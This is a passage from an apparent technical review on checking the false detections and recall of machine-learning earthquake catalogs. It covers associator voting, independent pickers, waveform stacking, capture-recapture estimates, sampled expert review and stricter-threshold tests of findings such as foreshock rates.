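| Non-seismic evidence | Almost nothing | Blasts and other signals that are not earthquakes |

The order can change with the details. Template matching is much less independent of a picker if the picker supplied the templates, for example.

### The same picker on shifted windows

A neural picker reads a continuous recording in windows of fixed length. Park, Beroza and Ellsworth (2022), in *Caution*, point out that a small change to the input, such as starting the window at a different time, can change the picks substantially. Conventional software does not have this problem. They use the start of the 2019 Ridgecrest sequence to show how such arbitrary choices affect the numbers of true and false picks. As one remedy, they discuss running the picker on several overlapping windows and keeping only the picks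 that appear in enough of them.

*Test-Time Augmentations and Quality Controls for Improving Regional Seismic Phase Picking* measures how reliable picks (estimated arrival times of seismic waves) are when they change little after the recording is altered. The study used 180,000 recordings of P waves from earthquakes roughly 200 to 2,000 kilometres away, with arrival times reviewed by analysts. A network called PickNet estimated each arrival time in four ways: from the unaltered recording, and by averaging over time shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, over eight frequency filters, and over rotations of the three directions of motion. The study kept a pick only if the four times had a standard deviation below 0.5 seconds.

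This rule kept 76% of the picks, and the share within half a second of the analyst's time rose from 49% to 63%. These figures imply that only about 5% of the discarded picks were that accurate, so an unstable pick is very probably bad. However, 37% of the kept picks were still off by more than half a second, so stability is a much less reliable sign that a pick is good.

Time shifts alone barely changed PickNet's output, probably because its training had included shifted recordings. Park, Delbridge and Shelly (2024), in *Making phase-picking neural networks more consistent and interpretable*, recommend this kind of training, along with a filter inside the network that prevents distortion when the network reduces the sampling rate. Both changes make a picker more consistent and can make its scores follow the signal-to-noise ratio. But a network trained to give the same output after a shift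 will do so even when that output is wrong, so a shift test reveals fewer errors the better this training works.

### Voting among five associators

Liao and Lee tested whether associators can be used to check one another by running five of them on identical picks. REAL counts the picks that fit each trial location on a grid, and PyOcto searches by dividing space into smaller and smaller boxes. GaMMA fits a statistical model to groups of picks. Backproj3D adds up pick probabilities at each point of a grid, and GENIE is a neural network trained on synthetic arrival times.

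The picks came from RED-PAN, a neural picker, running on stations across Taiwan. Liao and Lee built two benchmarks from them:

- **Regional.** This has 28,129 cataloged earthquakes, each alone in a 20-minute window. An associator can split or misplace the earthquake, but has no second earthquake to confuse it with.
- **Hualien.** This has 11,917 earthquakes from the first six days of a sequence that began with a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in April 2024. On the first day there were about 41 every 20 minutes, so their waves often overlapped.

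Each benchmark has one version with only earthquake picks and another with added noise picks, which are shifted in time so that they no longer fit a common source. In the regional benchmark, each noise pick is shifted by its own random amount. In the Hualien benchmark, the P and S picks from one detection are shifted together, which makes the noise harder to reject because each pair keeps a realistic time gap.

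The voting rule keeps an event if at least two of the five associators report it, with origin times within 4 seconds and positions within 15 kilometres. The program then pools their picks, locates the event again and removes duplicates. With noise picks added, the results were:

| Method | Regional precision | Regional recall | Hualien precision | Hualien recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-vote rule | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.885 | 0.841 |
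| PyOcto | 0.933 | 0.911 | 0.786 | 0.776 |
| REAL | 0.898 | 0.841 | 0.620 | 0.688 |
| Backproj3D | 0.905 | 0.819 | 0.532 | 0.889 |
| GENIE | 0.947 | 0.864 | 0.882 | 0.643 |
| GaMMA | 0.907 | 0.748 | 0.557 | 0.393 |

On the regional benchmark, false positives made up 5.3% to 10.2% of the events from single associators and 4.2% of those from the vote. On the Hualien benchmark, the figures were 11.8% to 46.8% for single associators and 11.5% for the vote.

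The vote was only slightly more precise than the cleanest single associator, GENIE, but the voted Hualien catalog contained 84% of the earthquakes, while GENIE's contained 64%. A seismologist would also not know in advance which associator would do best in a new region. PyOcto had the best overall score of the five on the regional benchmark but the most false positives on the Hualien picks before any noise was added.

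The number of votes is informative too. On the regional benchmark with noise, 27% of events with two votes were false, compared with 1% of those with five. Requiring more votes would still have made the catalog worse overall. Liao and Lee measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score was 0.942 with two votes required. It would fall to 0.928 with three, 0.896 with four and 0.802 with five, because the catalog would lose too many real earthquakes. Instead of requiring more votes, a catalog could list the number of votes for each event, so that someone who needs very few false positives could select only the events with five.

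Voting was most effective against events built from unrelated noise picks. REAL built 653 of these on the regional benchmark, and only 20 remained after the vote. That is still more than independent errors would produce. If all five associators had built 653 false events at unrelated times, only about one pair in the whole benchmark would have fallen within 4 seconds of each other, and fewer would also have matched in position. Some of the excess may arise because all the associators make more mistakes in the noisiest windows. They also use the same picks, so a misleading group of picks can cause errors in more than one of them.

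The vote was less effective at filtering out real earthquakes that had been misplaced. With no noise picks, 5.2% to 8.3% of the events from single associators were false positives, nearly all split or misplaced earthquakes, and the vote reduced this to 3.8%. If two associators misplace an earthquake in the same way, the vote confirms the wrong location. Several associators also merged the same overlapping aftershocks. On the two busiest days at Hualien, Backproj3D scored slightly better than the vote when the data contained only recorded picks.

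The benchmarks do not test the picker. If RED-PAN marks false arrivals at many stations in a plausible order, all five associators may group them into the same false event. Of the 11,917 Hualien earthquakes, 9,423 came from template matching, in which a program looked for groups of RED-PAN picks whose arrival times fit the pattern of a known earthquake. When Liao and Lee shifted each station's picks at random, the program found no matches. That is good evidence against chance matches, but the method still favours earthquakes close to known ones. It also can't find an earthquake for which RED-PAN made too few picks, so the recall figures leave out some earthquakes that the picker missed.

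### Another picker

Running a second picker can expose mistakes that an associator must accept as input. Aguilar Suarez and Beroza used PhaseNet and EQTransformer to look for errors in 8.6 million labelled recordings. They examined a recording labelled as noise further when both networks agreed on at least one arrival in it.

The results varied greatly between datasets. In STEAD, a global collection, the two pickers flagged 208 noise recordings, and 194 of these (93%) did contain earthquakes. In a collection from Texas, the same pickers and rule flagged 458, but only 16 (3%) contained a clear earthquake. Some of the other 442 may contain earthquakes too faint for a person to recognise. Even so, a human confirmation rate measured in one place may be badly wrong elsewhere.

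Requiring two methods to agree also discards real earthquakes. Aguilar Suarez and Beroza saw several recordings in which PhaseNet correctly found more than one earthquake and EQTransformer, run with conservative settings, did not.

Pickers trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. On average, 3.9% of the examples that Aguilar Suarez and Beroza checked had faulty labels, most often because a recording contained an earthquake that nobody had marked. Training on such examples teaches a network to treat some real arrivals as noise, so two networks trained on them may miss the same kinds of earthquake.

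This also makes it harder to use pickers to check the labels. The two pickers found unmarked earthquakes in only 0.01% of STEAD's earthquake recordings, compared with 1.5% to 8% in the other seven collections. Aguilar Suarez and Beroza attribute the low rate to careful quality control and STEAD's short recordings. But EQTransformer was trained on STEAD, and they acknowledge that this may bias their pair of pickers towards agreeing with STEAD's labels.

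Networks with different designs can still make the same mistakes if they are trained on the same data. Münchmeyer and colleagues show the output of several networks for a distant earthquake, a type of event missing from the Italian data used to train them. Only one network, GPD, responded, and its scores were too low to count as a detection. A researcher who treated the other networks' lack of response as independent evidence would have been confident that no earthquake had happened. A second picker trained on different recordings, preferably with labels from different analysts, is a better check than a new design trained on the same data.

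### Template matching and waveform stacking

Template matching uses a different principle, but researchers often take its templates from a picker's detections. *Comparing and integrating artificial intelligence and similarity search detection techniques* did this with EQTransformer's detections of earthquake sequences in the southern Apennines of Italy. The combined method increased the automatic catalog 21-fold and the manual catalog sevenfold. According to the study, such lists can contain many false positives, so it selected events by how closely they matched.

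As at Santorini, these matches cannot fully confirm the picker's detections, because a template made from noise can match similar noise. The study also used FAST, which finds repeating signals by comparing a recording with itself and needs no templates or labelled examples. FAST is more independent of the picker, but it found far fewer events than the combined method, so many detections would have no match in its list.

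Waveform stacking does not use picks. For each possible source position, a program shifts the recordings by the predicted travel times and adds them. A real earthquake usually produces one sharp peak where the waves line up, while noise produces a blur.

*A computer vision-based approach to clean seismic catalogues* used stacking to check an earthquake catalog from the Hengill geothermal area in Iceland. Automatic software had built the catalog from picks, requiring at least ten per event. The study made a stacked image for each of the 12,374 events, and a neural network trained entirely on synthetic examples classified 1,102 of them as noise. The researchers inspected all 1,102 by hand and judged that 965 were noise and 137 were real earthquakes.

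At least 7.8% of the original catalog was therefore false. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers did not inspect the 11,272 events the network accepted. The 965 also include real earthquakes that the catalog had wrongly placed inside the area. One event classified as noise had a magnitude of 2.5 and was probably volcanic.

The network's mistakes were concentrated among its less certain rejections. It gave each event a score from 0 for noise to 1 for an earthquake. About three quarters of the rejected events scored below 0.1, and only 37 of these were real. Of the remaining quarter, 100 events, or more than a third, were real. A seismologist who inspected only that quarter would have recovered most of the 137 earthquakes the network had wrongly rejected. Many of the 137 were below magnitude 0.5 and visible at only a few stations, so stacking had little signal to add up.

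This check was fairly independent of the original catalog because it used neither the picks nor a neural network trained on labelled earthquakes. But it used the same recordings, so a non-earthquake signal that reached the whole seismic network could still cause false detections in both methods.

### Other stations and other kinds of evidence

Recordings from stations far apart share much less noise. Slinkard and colleagues searched the recordings from three stations in central Asia separately, each with its own set of templates. They counted a detection as confirmed if another station detected an event with an origin time within 4 seconds of it, if one of two existing bulletins listed it, or if its correlation with the template was above 0.7.

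At each station, 66% to 75% of the detections passed at least one of these tests. Comparison with other stations was by far the most useful test, confirming 57% to 71%. The two bulletins together confirmed only 14% at station KURK. High correlation confirmed few events that the other tests had not.

The confirmed share is lower if each event counts only once. Slinkard and colleagues confirmed 6,563 of the network's 12,506 different events, or 52%. Counting detections gives a higher share because an event recorded at two stations adds two confirmed detections, while an event recorded at one station adds only one detection, which is usually unconfirmed.

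The other 48% may still be real. A small earthquake may be detectable at only one station, and the null test with reversed templates suggests that random noise explains few of these detections.

That null test also showed that two stations rarely give a false alarm at the same moment. Slinkard and colleagues calculated that, for independent stations with 1,000 templates each and one false alarm per template per year, two stations would agree by chance about once every eight years, and three about once every 62,000 years. An earthquake outside the region could break the assumption of independence by triggering several stations at once.

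Non-seismic evidence can be even more independent. A mine's blasting log can show that a detection was an explosion, and satellite measurements can show that the ground moved. But most small earthquakes leave no measurable trace except seismic waves, so non-seismic evidence rarely helps with the events that most need checking.

### Disputed earthquakes beneath Long Beach

A second method can also disagree with the first without settling the question. In *Imaging widespread seismicity at midlower crustal depths beneath Long Beach, CA*, Inbal, Clayton and Ampuero used 5,200 closely spaced sensors to search for small earthquakes under the city. To reduce noise from the surface, they calculated what the waves would have looked like 5 kilometres underground, then stacked the results. They found many new events, and their work suggested that earthquakes extended below 20 kilometres into the upper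 mantle. Seismologists had generally thought that rock this deep beneath continental faults deforms without earthquakes.

*Revisiting evidence for widespread seismicity in the upper mantle under Los Angeles* (Yang, Liu and Beroza, 2021) examined data from a neighbouring array of about 2,500 sensors. The researchers randomly reassigned the recordings to different sensor positions, which should prevent waves from a real source from lining up. In one night's data, detections fell by only 24%, so most of the detections were probably artifacts.

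Yang and colleagues also questioned the original detection threshold. Inbal and colleagues had assumed that noise follows a bell curve, which would give almost no false alarms in 10,800 time windows. Yang and colleagues fitted a different curve to the recorded noise and expected about 17 false alarms. They then kept only detections clearly stronger than those in the randomised data, which removed nearly all the events deeper than 20 kilometres.

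The original team replied in Inbal, Ampuero and Clayton (2025), *Earthquake Detectability and Depth Resolution with Dense Arrays in Long Beach, California*. They calculated that the first array, although only 20% wider than the second, resolves events below 20 kilometres about twice as well. They also found that calculating what the recorded waves would have looked like underground made small earthquakes much easier to detect. Yang and colleagues had left out this step after it did not improve the images in their own tests.

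The second study used a different array and different processing, and either could explain why it did not find the deep events. The original detections may have been false, or the second method may have been too insensitive to detect real events. A more direct test would randomise the recordings from the first array and keep the original processing. Helium isotopes measured along the fault provide some non-seismic evidence that it reaches the mantle, but they cannot show that any particular detection was an earthquake.

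### Estimating how many earthquakes both methods missed

The overlap between two lists can also give an estimate of recall. Suppose one method lists 1,000 real earthquakes, another lists 800, and 600 appear on both lists. The first method found 600 of the second method's 800, or 75%. If it found the same share of all earthquakes, its 1,000 detections are 75% of the total, which must be about 1,333. In symbols,

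N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of earthquakes on both. The second method's recall is 800/1,333, or 60%. Together the lists contain 1,200 different earthquakes, so both methods missed about 133.

The estimate assumes that an earthquake found by one method is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the second. This is usually false, because large earthquakes near a station are easy for every method to find. If the first method is k times as likely to find an earthquake on the second list as it is to find earthquakes in general, the formula gives the true total divided by k. For example, if there were really 2,000 earthquakes, the first method's recall would be 50%, but it could still find 75% of those on the second list. Then k would be 1.5, and the lists would have the same lengths and overlap as before.

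Earthquakes that neither method can detect appear on neither list. If there were 4,000 of them in addition to the original 1,333, the formula would still give 1,333, but the first method's recall would be 19%.

The formula can greatly underestimate the total when analysts supply one of the lists. In the earlier example of a region with 10,000 earthquakes, the machine found 995, the analysts listed the 120 clearest, and 115 were on both lists. The formula gives a total of 1,038, about a tenth of the true number. Estimating each magnitude range separately helps only partly. Between magnitudes 1 and 2, the machine found 450 earthquakes, including all 20 on the analysts' list, so the formula gives 450 instead of the true 900. Below magnitude 1, the analysts listed none, so the formula gives no answer.

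False positives usually push the estimated total up instead. Suppose the lists of 1,000 and 800 real earthquakes also contain 500 and 200 false detections, none of them shared. The lists now have 1,500 and 1,000 entries but still share 600, so the estimated total rises from 1,333 to 2,500. The first method's recall appears to be 60% instead of 75%.

Shared false positives inflate a method's estimated recall. Suppose two methods detect 1,000 and 800 real events, with 600 in common. The first method found 600 of the second's 800, so its estimated recall is 75%. If both lists also contain the same 300 false events, they have 1,300 and 1,100 entries and share 900. The first method's recall then appears to be 82%, and the false events can't be identified from the overlap.

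A third list can show that some earthquakes are easier for every method to detect. If the first method finds 75% of the events on the second list but 95% of those also on the third, the methods are probably not independent, which would make the two-list estimate too low. A third list cannot reveal earthquakes that none of the three methods can detect.

Slinkard and colleagues' results show how far off a two-list estimate can be. Of the events they detected, 976 were in an international bulletin, 973 were in Kazakhstan's national bulletin, and 1,637 were in at least one of the two. That leaves 312 in both, so the formula gives about 3,040 real events. But the team confirmed 6,563, more than twice as many. Mining explosions seem to have been the most common type of event detected, and the Kazakh bulletin leaves most of them out. Small explosions were probably too weak for the international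 bulletin, so a large part of what the stations recorded had almost no chance of appearing on either list.

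## Having experts review a sample

When an event is strong enough to see in the recordings, an expert can decide whether it is real. Nobody can do this for a whole machine catalog. At 30 seconds an event, one person would need 7,500 hours, or about four working years, to review 900,000 events. Reviewing 300 would take two and a half hours, and a well-chosen 300 can reveal a lot about the rest. This measures only precision, because the catalog doesn't include the earthquakes the machine missed.

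### Drawing the sample

The sample has to be random. Suppose experts review 300 events drawn at random from a catalog of 900,000 and find no false ones. If a share p of the catalog were false, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is 0.00994, so the experts can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the catalog is false. Dividing 3 by the number of events reviewed gives nearly the same limit. At a limit of 1%, as many as 9,000 events could be false. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the experts would have to review about 3,000 events without finding a false one.

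The size of the catalog hardly affects these limits, but the mix of events in the sample matters a lot. Suppose the catalog has 100,000 clear events, of which 1% are false, and 800,000 faint ones, of which 20% are false. In total, 161,000 events, or about 18% of the catalog, are false, but experts who reviewed only clear events would report an error rate of 1%.

A better design divides the catalog into bands by magnitude and by the detector's confidence, then draws events at random within each band. The overall estimate weights each band by its size:

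false share = Σ (Nₕ/N) pₕ

Here Nₕ is the number of events in band h, N is the number in the whole catalog, and pₕ is the share of that band's sample that is false. With 300 events from each of the two bands, the experts would be expected to find 3 false clear events and 60 false faint ones. Pooling the samples without weights would give 63 out of 600, or 10.5%. The weighted estimate is 18%, give or take about 4 percentage points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the faint band, so extra reviewing time should go there.

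Experts also need to check events that look clear. Bobrov, Coyne and colleagues (2012), in *International Data Centre*, describe a review at the centre that processes seismic recordings for the nuclear test ban treaty. They used template matching to search for aftershocks of a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near Sumatra. An early list for the first three days included 25 new events detected at all seven stations in the search, which should have made them the most reliable on the list. Analysts found that 20 of the 25 were echoes (late or reflected waves from large aftershocks). The other five were real, and one had a magnitude of 4.95.

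The full search produced 4,924 events, of which 2,763 did not match the analysts' existing list. The centre did not have enough analysts to check them all, so Bobrov and colleagues drew a random sample of about 10%, which they called an "exit poll". They also had analysts review every new event with six or seven stations, because the centre most needed to catch those. The combination is sensible, provided that the additional events don't count towards the random sample's error rate.

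That error rate would not apply to the 2,161 events that matched the list. The list held only 1,182 earthquakes, so at least 979 of the matching events must have been duplicates, echoes or other earthquakes very close in time. *Effects of stochastic and natural seismic noise*, which uses the same kind of search, also warns that false events can match real ones on the analysts' list.

### Hiding the machine's verdict

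Reviewers who know that a detector has reported an earthquake may see one in an ambiguous recording. To measure this, a researcher can mix noise windows in with the detections and hide which are which. If reviewers accept 5 of 100 noise windows as earthquakes, their false acceptance rate is about 5%. The noise should come from the same stations and hours as the detections, or reviewers may learn to tell the two groups apart.

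The machine's picks can also show reviewers which windows it classed as detections, if only those windows have picks. One solution is to use false events from a null test as the noise windows, because those have picks too. Reviewers can also answer once without seeing any picks and again with them.

At least two people should review the same events independently. *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation* (2026) recommends treating human labels as imperfect observations and reporting how much analysts agree. It notes that the boundary between noise and a weak volcanic event can be subjective.

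Raw agreement can sound better than it is. If two reviewers each accept 80% of the events, they would agree on 68% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they actually agree on 85%, κ is 0.17/0.32, or 0.53. That is a little over half of the possible improvement on chance.

Reviewers can measure agreement only on events that both have judged. In the Albanian aftershock study by Woollam and colleagues, two analysts worked on different amounts of data. One's final list had 209 earthquakes and the other's had 43, with 33 in common, so these counts are not evidence of wide disagreement. Woollam and colleagues could compare arrival times for the shared earthquakes, and they found that the machines' bias was no larger than the difference between the two analysts.

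Reviewers also need to be able to answer "cannot tell". Suppose they judge 180 of 300 faint events real and 45 false, and cannot decide about 75. The false share of the sample is then somewhere between 15% and 40%. Leaving out the undecided events would give 20%, but this assumes they are false as often as the others, which may not hold because they are probably the hardest cases.

### What reviewers need to see

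A short trace from one station is often not enough to judge a detection. *Earthquake Catalog*, a set of slides from a 2025 workshop for seismologists, recommends plotting recordings from many stations in order of distance and marking both the machine's picks and the predicted arrival times. Reviewers can then see how fast the signal crossed the network.

If one station is 10 kilometres from the source and another is 40 kilometres away in the same direction, a P wave travelling at 6 kilometres a second reaches the second station 5 seconds after the first. A sound wave from an aircraft or an explosion, travelling at 0.33 kilometres a second, takes 91 seconds to travel between them. Waves from a deep, distant earthquake come up steeply from below and reach both stations at almost the same time. The reviewer needs a window of several minutes to tell these apart.

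The plot should include stations that recorded nothing. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) explains that in test ban monitoring, the picks of a false event may fit a common source reasonably well, but analysts become suspicious when another station should have detected the event and did not. A plot of only the stations with picks would omit that evidence.

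For weak events, reviewers can also look at stacked traces. But if the program aligns the traces by their highest peaks instead of their predicted arrival times, even pure noise will produce a peak in the stack, so the noise windows should go through the same processing.

Reviewers should see what happened just before the event, too. The workshop slides list "new" earthquakes from a sequence in Puerto Rico that the official catalog lacked. The largest, at magnitude 4.76, was a false detection in the late waves of a bigger earthquake, while another of magnitude 4.32 was real. After inspecting such cases, seismologists wrote a rule to remove a new event if it met four conditions:

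- it came within 45 seconds of the previous event
- it had 14 or fewer picks
- the previous event had at least five more picks
- the two magnitudes were within one unit of each other

A real aftershock could meet all four conditions, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the events that the rule removes.

### Why a few figures are weak evidence

Papers about new earthquake catalogs often show recordings of a few newly detected earthquakes. If the researchers chose the examples, the recordings show only that the catalog contains some real events. Even if 99% of a catalog's 900,000 detections were false, the researchers would have 9,000 real ones to choose from.

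Random examples are fairer, but a handful of them cannot show that the error rate is low. If 18% of the events in a catalog are false, six randomly chosen events still have a 30% chance of all being real. When all six are real, the 95% upper limit on the false share is 39%.

*OKSP* (2021) tests a neural picker on an earthquake sequence near Puerto Armuelles, Panama. It shows randomly selected events at each of several confidence thresholds, so readers can see how the signals change as the threshold falls. Its lower limit of 80% was based partly on signal quality.

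*Deep learning for low-magnitude earthquake detection on a multi-level sensor network* (2021) includes a table of individual detections, with the number of stations and the verdict for each. For example, the false alarms on December 3 and 10, 2017, each came from two stations, as did a December 2 detection that the study counts as a real event missing from the catalog. Readers can use such a table to calculate separate error rates for two-station and five-station detections.

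### The review behind FAST's 7.5% false detection rate

In *Unsupervised Large-Scale Search for Similar Earthquake Signals*, Yoon, Bergen and colleagues (2019) used FAST, the program that finds repeating signals without templates, to search 6 to 11 years of recordings from 11 stations near California's Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant. After removing duplicates automatically, they inspected all 29,623 remaining candidates by eye, rather than a sample, using three-minute windows from all the available stations.

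They then used what they had seen to write rules for discarding signals that were not earthquakes. The rules kept everything detected at five or more stations but removed many weaker detections, including some from periods when survey crews were sending vibrations into the ground. This left 5,048 candidates, which Yoon and colleagues classified by comparing them with existing catalogs and inspecting the rest again:

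| Verdict | Events |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes already in a catalog | 4,134 |
| New local earthquakes | 420 |
| Background noise | 379 |
| Sound waves | 62 |
| Duplicates | 30 |
| Quarry blasts already in a catalog | 18 |
| Deep, distant earthquakes | 5 |

The published false detection rate of 7.5% comes from 379 false detections out of 5,048. (A 2018 account of what appears to be the same search groups the verdicts differently and gives 397 false detections.) But most of the 5,048 were earthquakes that analysts already knew about. Among the 896 detections that no catalog listed, 42% were noise and 47% were new local earthquakes. The 42% is more useful than the 7.5% for deciding whether to believe a new detection.

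The 7.5% also applies to the list after rules had removed 24,575 candidates, and Yoon and colleagues designed those rules by looking at the same data. The rules might remove less of the noise in recordings from other years or another network, so a fair test would need a fresh sample. Yoon and colleagues describe the manual inspection as a limitation and suggest replacing it with automatic classification.

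### Checking the labels that train the machines

Experts can also review only the cases that a program has flagged, as Aguilar Suarez and Beroza did in their November 2025 audit of labelled training data. They report an average error rate of 3.9% across eight datasets, weighting each equally even though the smallest has 13,400 examples and the largest has 4.1 million. In the combined data, 444,133 of about 8.13 million examples are faulty, or 5.5%. That combined rate is the relevant one for training a picker on all eight datasets, but the individual rates vary widely and are more useful for choosing among them.

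Reviewers have to check flagged cases from each dataset separately. Applying the 93% confirmation rate from STEAD's noise recordings to the Texas dataset would have given about 427 faulty recordings instead of 16. Aguilar Suarez and Beroza checked random samples of flagged data and adjusted their criteria to avoid rejecting good examples.

Reviewing flagged cases cannot reveal errors that both models miss, including any learned from their training labels. Aguilar Suarez and Beroza therefore treat 3.9% as a lower limit. They also did not count badly timed arrivals or labelled earthquakes with no visible signal, because their automatic screening did not transfer well between datasets.

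A random sample of unflagged recordings would test for missed errors, but it would have to be large. STEAD has 235,426 noise recordings. If reviewers checked 300 unflagged ones and found no earthquakes, up to about 2,350 of the rest could still contain one, which is 12 times the 194 that the audit found.

### Cleaning a catalog automatically

Researchers can also have a program remove false events and ask people to check its decisions. In the Icelandic example, 137 of the 1,102 events that the neural network rejected were real earthquakes. The network had classified 99% of synthetic test images correctly, but only 88% of its rejections in the real catalog were correct.

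According to *A computer vision-based approach to clean seismic catalogues*, the final catalog has 11,372 events, made up of the 11,272 that the network accepted and the 100 wrongly rejected earthquakes that scored above 0.1. The other 37 stayed out, although people had recognised them as real. (Elsewhere, the study describes restoring only five, which were above the original catalog's magnitude of completeness.) A fixed cutoff is easier to apply to catalogs too large for people to inspect, but here it discarded some known earthquakes.

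The precision of the cleaned catalog is unknown because nobody inspected the accepted events. Reviewing 300 randomly chosen accepted events would have taken much less work than the 1,102 inspections. If all 300 were real, we could be 95% confident that at most about 113 of the accepted events were false.

### Events too faint for experts to judge

*Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (Bobrov, Kitov and Zerbo, 2011) describes a program that made 71 new detections in an aftershock sequence in China. An experienced analyst had time to review 40 of them and confirmed 37 (93%). One of the other three was a real earthquake about 2,000 kilometres away that the program had misclassified as an aftershock. The analyst could find no signals for the remaining two.

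The 93% rate cannot be applied to all 71 events, because the analyst reviewed those detected at the most stations first. If all 31 unreviewed events were false detections, only 52% of the list would be confirmed earthquakes.

Bobrov, Kitov and Zerbo argue that the two events without visible signals may still be real, since template matching can find signals weaker than the noise. This is correct, but a false match would look the same to the analyst, so the lack of a visible signal doesn't settle whether the events are real.

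An analyst may also reject a real event because it does not meet the rules for listing. The test ban centre requires signals from at least three stations. In the Sumatra study, Bobrov and colleagues found that the third station's signal often had the right properties for a template match, but analysts could not find it by standard methods. Such a rejection means that the analyst could not confirm the event at three stations, not that no earthquake happened.

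Better plots help reviewers, but they don't make every earthquake visible. In the Icelandic study, stacked images of synthetic earthquakes below about magnitude 0 looked like images of pure noise.

A researcher can measure where expert review stops being useful by mixing in planted earthquakes as well as noise windows. If reviewers accept a share s of the planted earthquakes, a share f of the noise windows and a share y of the machine's detections, the estimated share of real detections is

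r = (y − f) / (s − f)

Suppose reviewers accept 30% of faint planted earthquakes, 5% of noise windows and 20% of the machine's faint detections. The estimated share of detections that are real is then (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.30 − 0.05), or 60%, three times the share the reviewers accepted. Even a detection they rejected has about a 53% chance of being real. With 300 detections reviewed, the margin of error on the 60% is about 18 percentage points, even if the acceptance rates for planted earthquakes and noise are known exactly. The planted earthquakes also have to be as hard to see as the real ones, or the estimate will be wrong.

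For still fainter events, reviewers might accept only 8% of planted earthquakes and 5% of noise windows. If 60% of the detections were real, reviewers would accept about 7% of all the detections. The estimated share of real detections would have a margin of error of about 95 percentage points either way, so the review would give almost no information about how many were real.

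## Checking whether scientific conclusions survive stricter thresholds

The importance of a catalog's false detections depends on what a researcher wants to conclude from it. If 5% of 10,000 detections are false and scattered at random, a map will still show the faults clearly, because the 500 false points are spread thinly among 9,500 real ones. False detections can much more easily undermine a claim that three small earthquakes came just before a large one. At the same error rate, there is a 14% chance that at least one of the three is false, and a single burst of noise could have produced all of them.

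Researchers can test a conclusion by removing the least certain detections, repeating the whole analysis and reporting both results. They first state the claim precisely, including the area, the period and the size of the effect. They should also choose the stricter threshold beforehand, because someone who tries many thresholds can often find one that gives the answer they want.

### What a stricter threshold removes

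The Southern California template-matching catalog suits this test because the Southern California Earthquake Data Center offers it in two versions. The full version has 1.81 million events whose correlations exceed 9.5 times the MAD, and the strict version has about 900,000 that exceed 12 times the MAD. The center also gives each event's detection value, so users can set their own threshold. It warns that both versions are fully automated and that people have reviewed only a subset of the events.

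*Effect of Mainshock Selection, Earthquake Catalog and Definition on Foreshock Rate Estimates* (Azad Khan, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports the catalog creators' estimate that 5% of events in the full version and at most 1% in the strict version are false. Those rates imply about 91,000 false events in the full version and up to 9,000 in the strict one. The stricter threshold therefore removes at least 82,000 false events, but it removes about 913,000 events in all, so roughly 90% of the discarded events are real.

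A stricter threshold can weaken a result simply by leaving fewer events. Suppose an area normally has 20 earthquakes a week and has 40 in the week after a large one. If earthquakes happened independently, a count that high would occur by chance about once in 19,000 weeks. If the stricter threshold removes half the events, all of them real, the counts fall to 10 and 20, and the higher count would occur by chance about once in 290 weeks. To allow for this, a researcher can remove the same number of events at random from the full catalog, matching the magnitudes of those the stricter threshold removed. If the result survives random removal but not the stricter threshold, false detections become a more likely explanation.

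### Two findings that depend on faint events

In this catalog, the 2012 swarm near Brawley built up gradually. That finding depends on 36 earthquakes, mostly around magnitude 0.5, that fill a ten-hour gap in the routine catalog. Ross and colleagues suggest the buildup may be linked to slow fault movement that nearby fluid injection had caused before the swarm.

Evenly spread false detections would be too rare near Brawley to explain the 36 events. The full catalog would have about 25 false events a day across all of Southern California, or about 10 in ten hours. However, Azad Khan and colleagues note that the full catalog also contains bursts of false detections caused by the processing. These bursts start or end at midnight, Universal Time, because the program calculated the MAD separately for each day. A researcher could check whether the early events begin or end at midnight and how many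 of them pass the stricter threshold. An analyst could also inspect all 36 in about 20 minutes.

The other finding concerns the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor-Cucapah earthquake, which struck Baja California in 2010. Ross and colleagues compared earthquake rates in the week after it with weekly rates over the previous two years. They found a significant increase out to about 175 kilometres from the earthquake using the routine catalog, and out to 275 kilometres using the machine catalog.

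The extra 100 kilometres affects the physical explanation. When a fault slips, it permanently changes the stress around it, but this change fades quickly with distance. At 175 kilometres, the change was about as large as the stress from solid Earth tides, so it could still have triggered earthquakes. Farther out it was negligible, which suggests that passing seismic waves triggered the earthquakes there.

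A constant rate of false detections would make such an increase harder to see. If the true rate rises from 100 to 150 a week and the detector adds 50 false events every week, the apparent increase is from 150 to 200, or 33% instead of 50%. False detections that the large earthquake caused are a bigger concern, because they would also become more common in the week after it. Waves from its many aftershocks could match templates from elsewhere in Southern California. Some of these false matches could pass the stricter threshold, so a researcher would also need to check that the arrival times fit the supposed locations.

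### The dispute over foreshocks

A foreshock is a smaller earthquake that comes shortly before a larger one, called the mainshock. Laboratory experiments and theory suggest that nearly all large earthquakes should have foreshocks, but seismologists had found them before fewer than half. One possible reason is that most foreshocks are too small to appear in routine catalogs.

Trugman and Ross (2019), in *Pervasive Foreshock Activity Across Southern California*, looked for them in the full machine catalog. For each of 46 mainshocks of magnitude 4 or above, they counted the events within 10 kilometres during the previous 20 days. They compared this count with a steady background rate, estimated after allowing for clustering. If the background would produce λ events in 20 days, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of n or more:

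P(N ≥ n) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀ⁿ⁻¹ λᵏe^(−λ)/k!

They counted a mainshock as having foreshocks if this chance was below 1%. If 5 events were expected, for example, 12 would be enough. By this definition, 33 of the 46 mainshocks (72%) had foreshocks, compared with 22 (48%) in the routine catalog. Better detection seemed to have revealed many foreshocks that analysts had missed.

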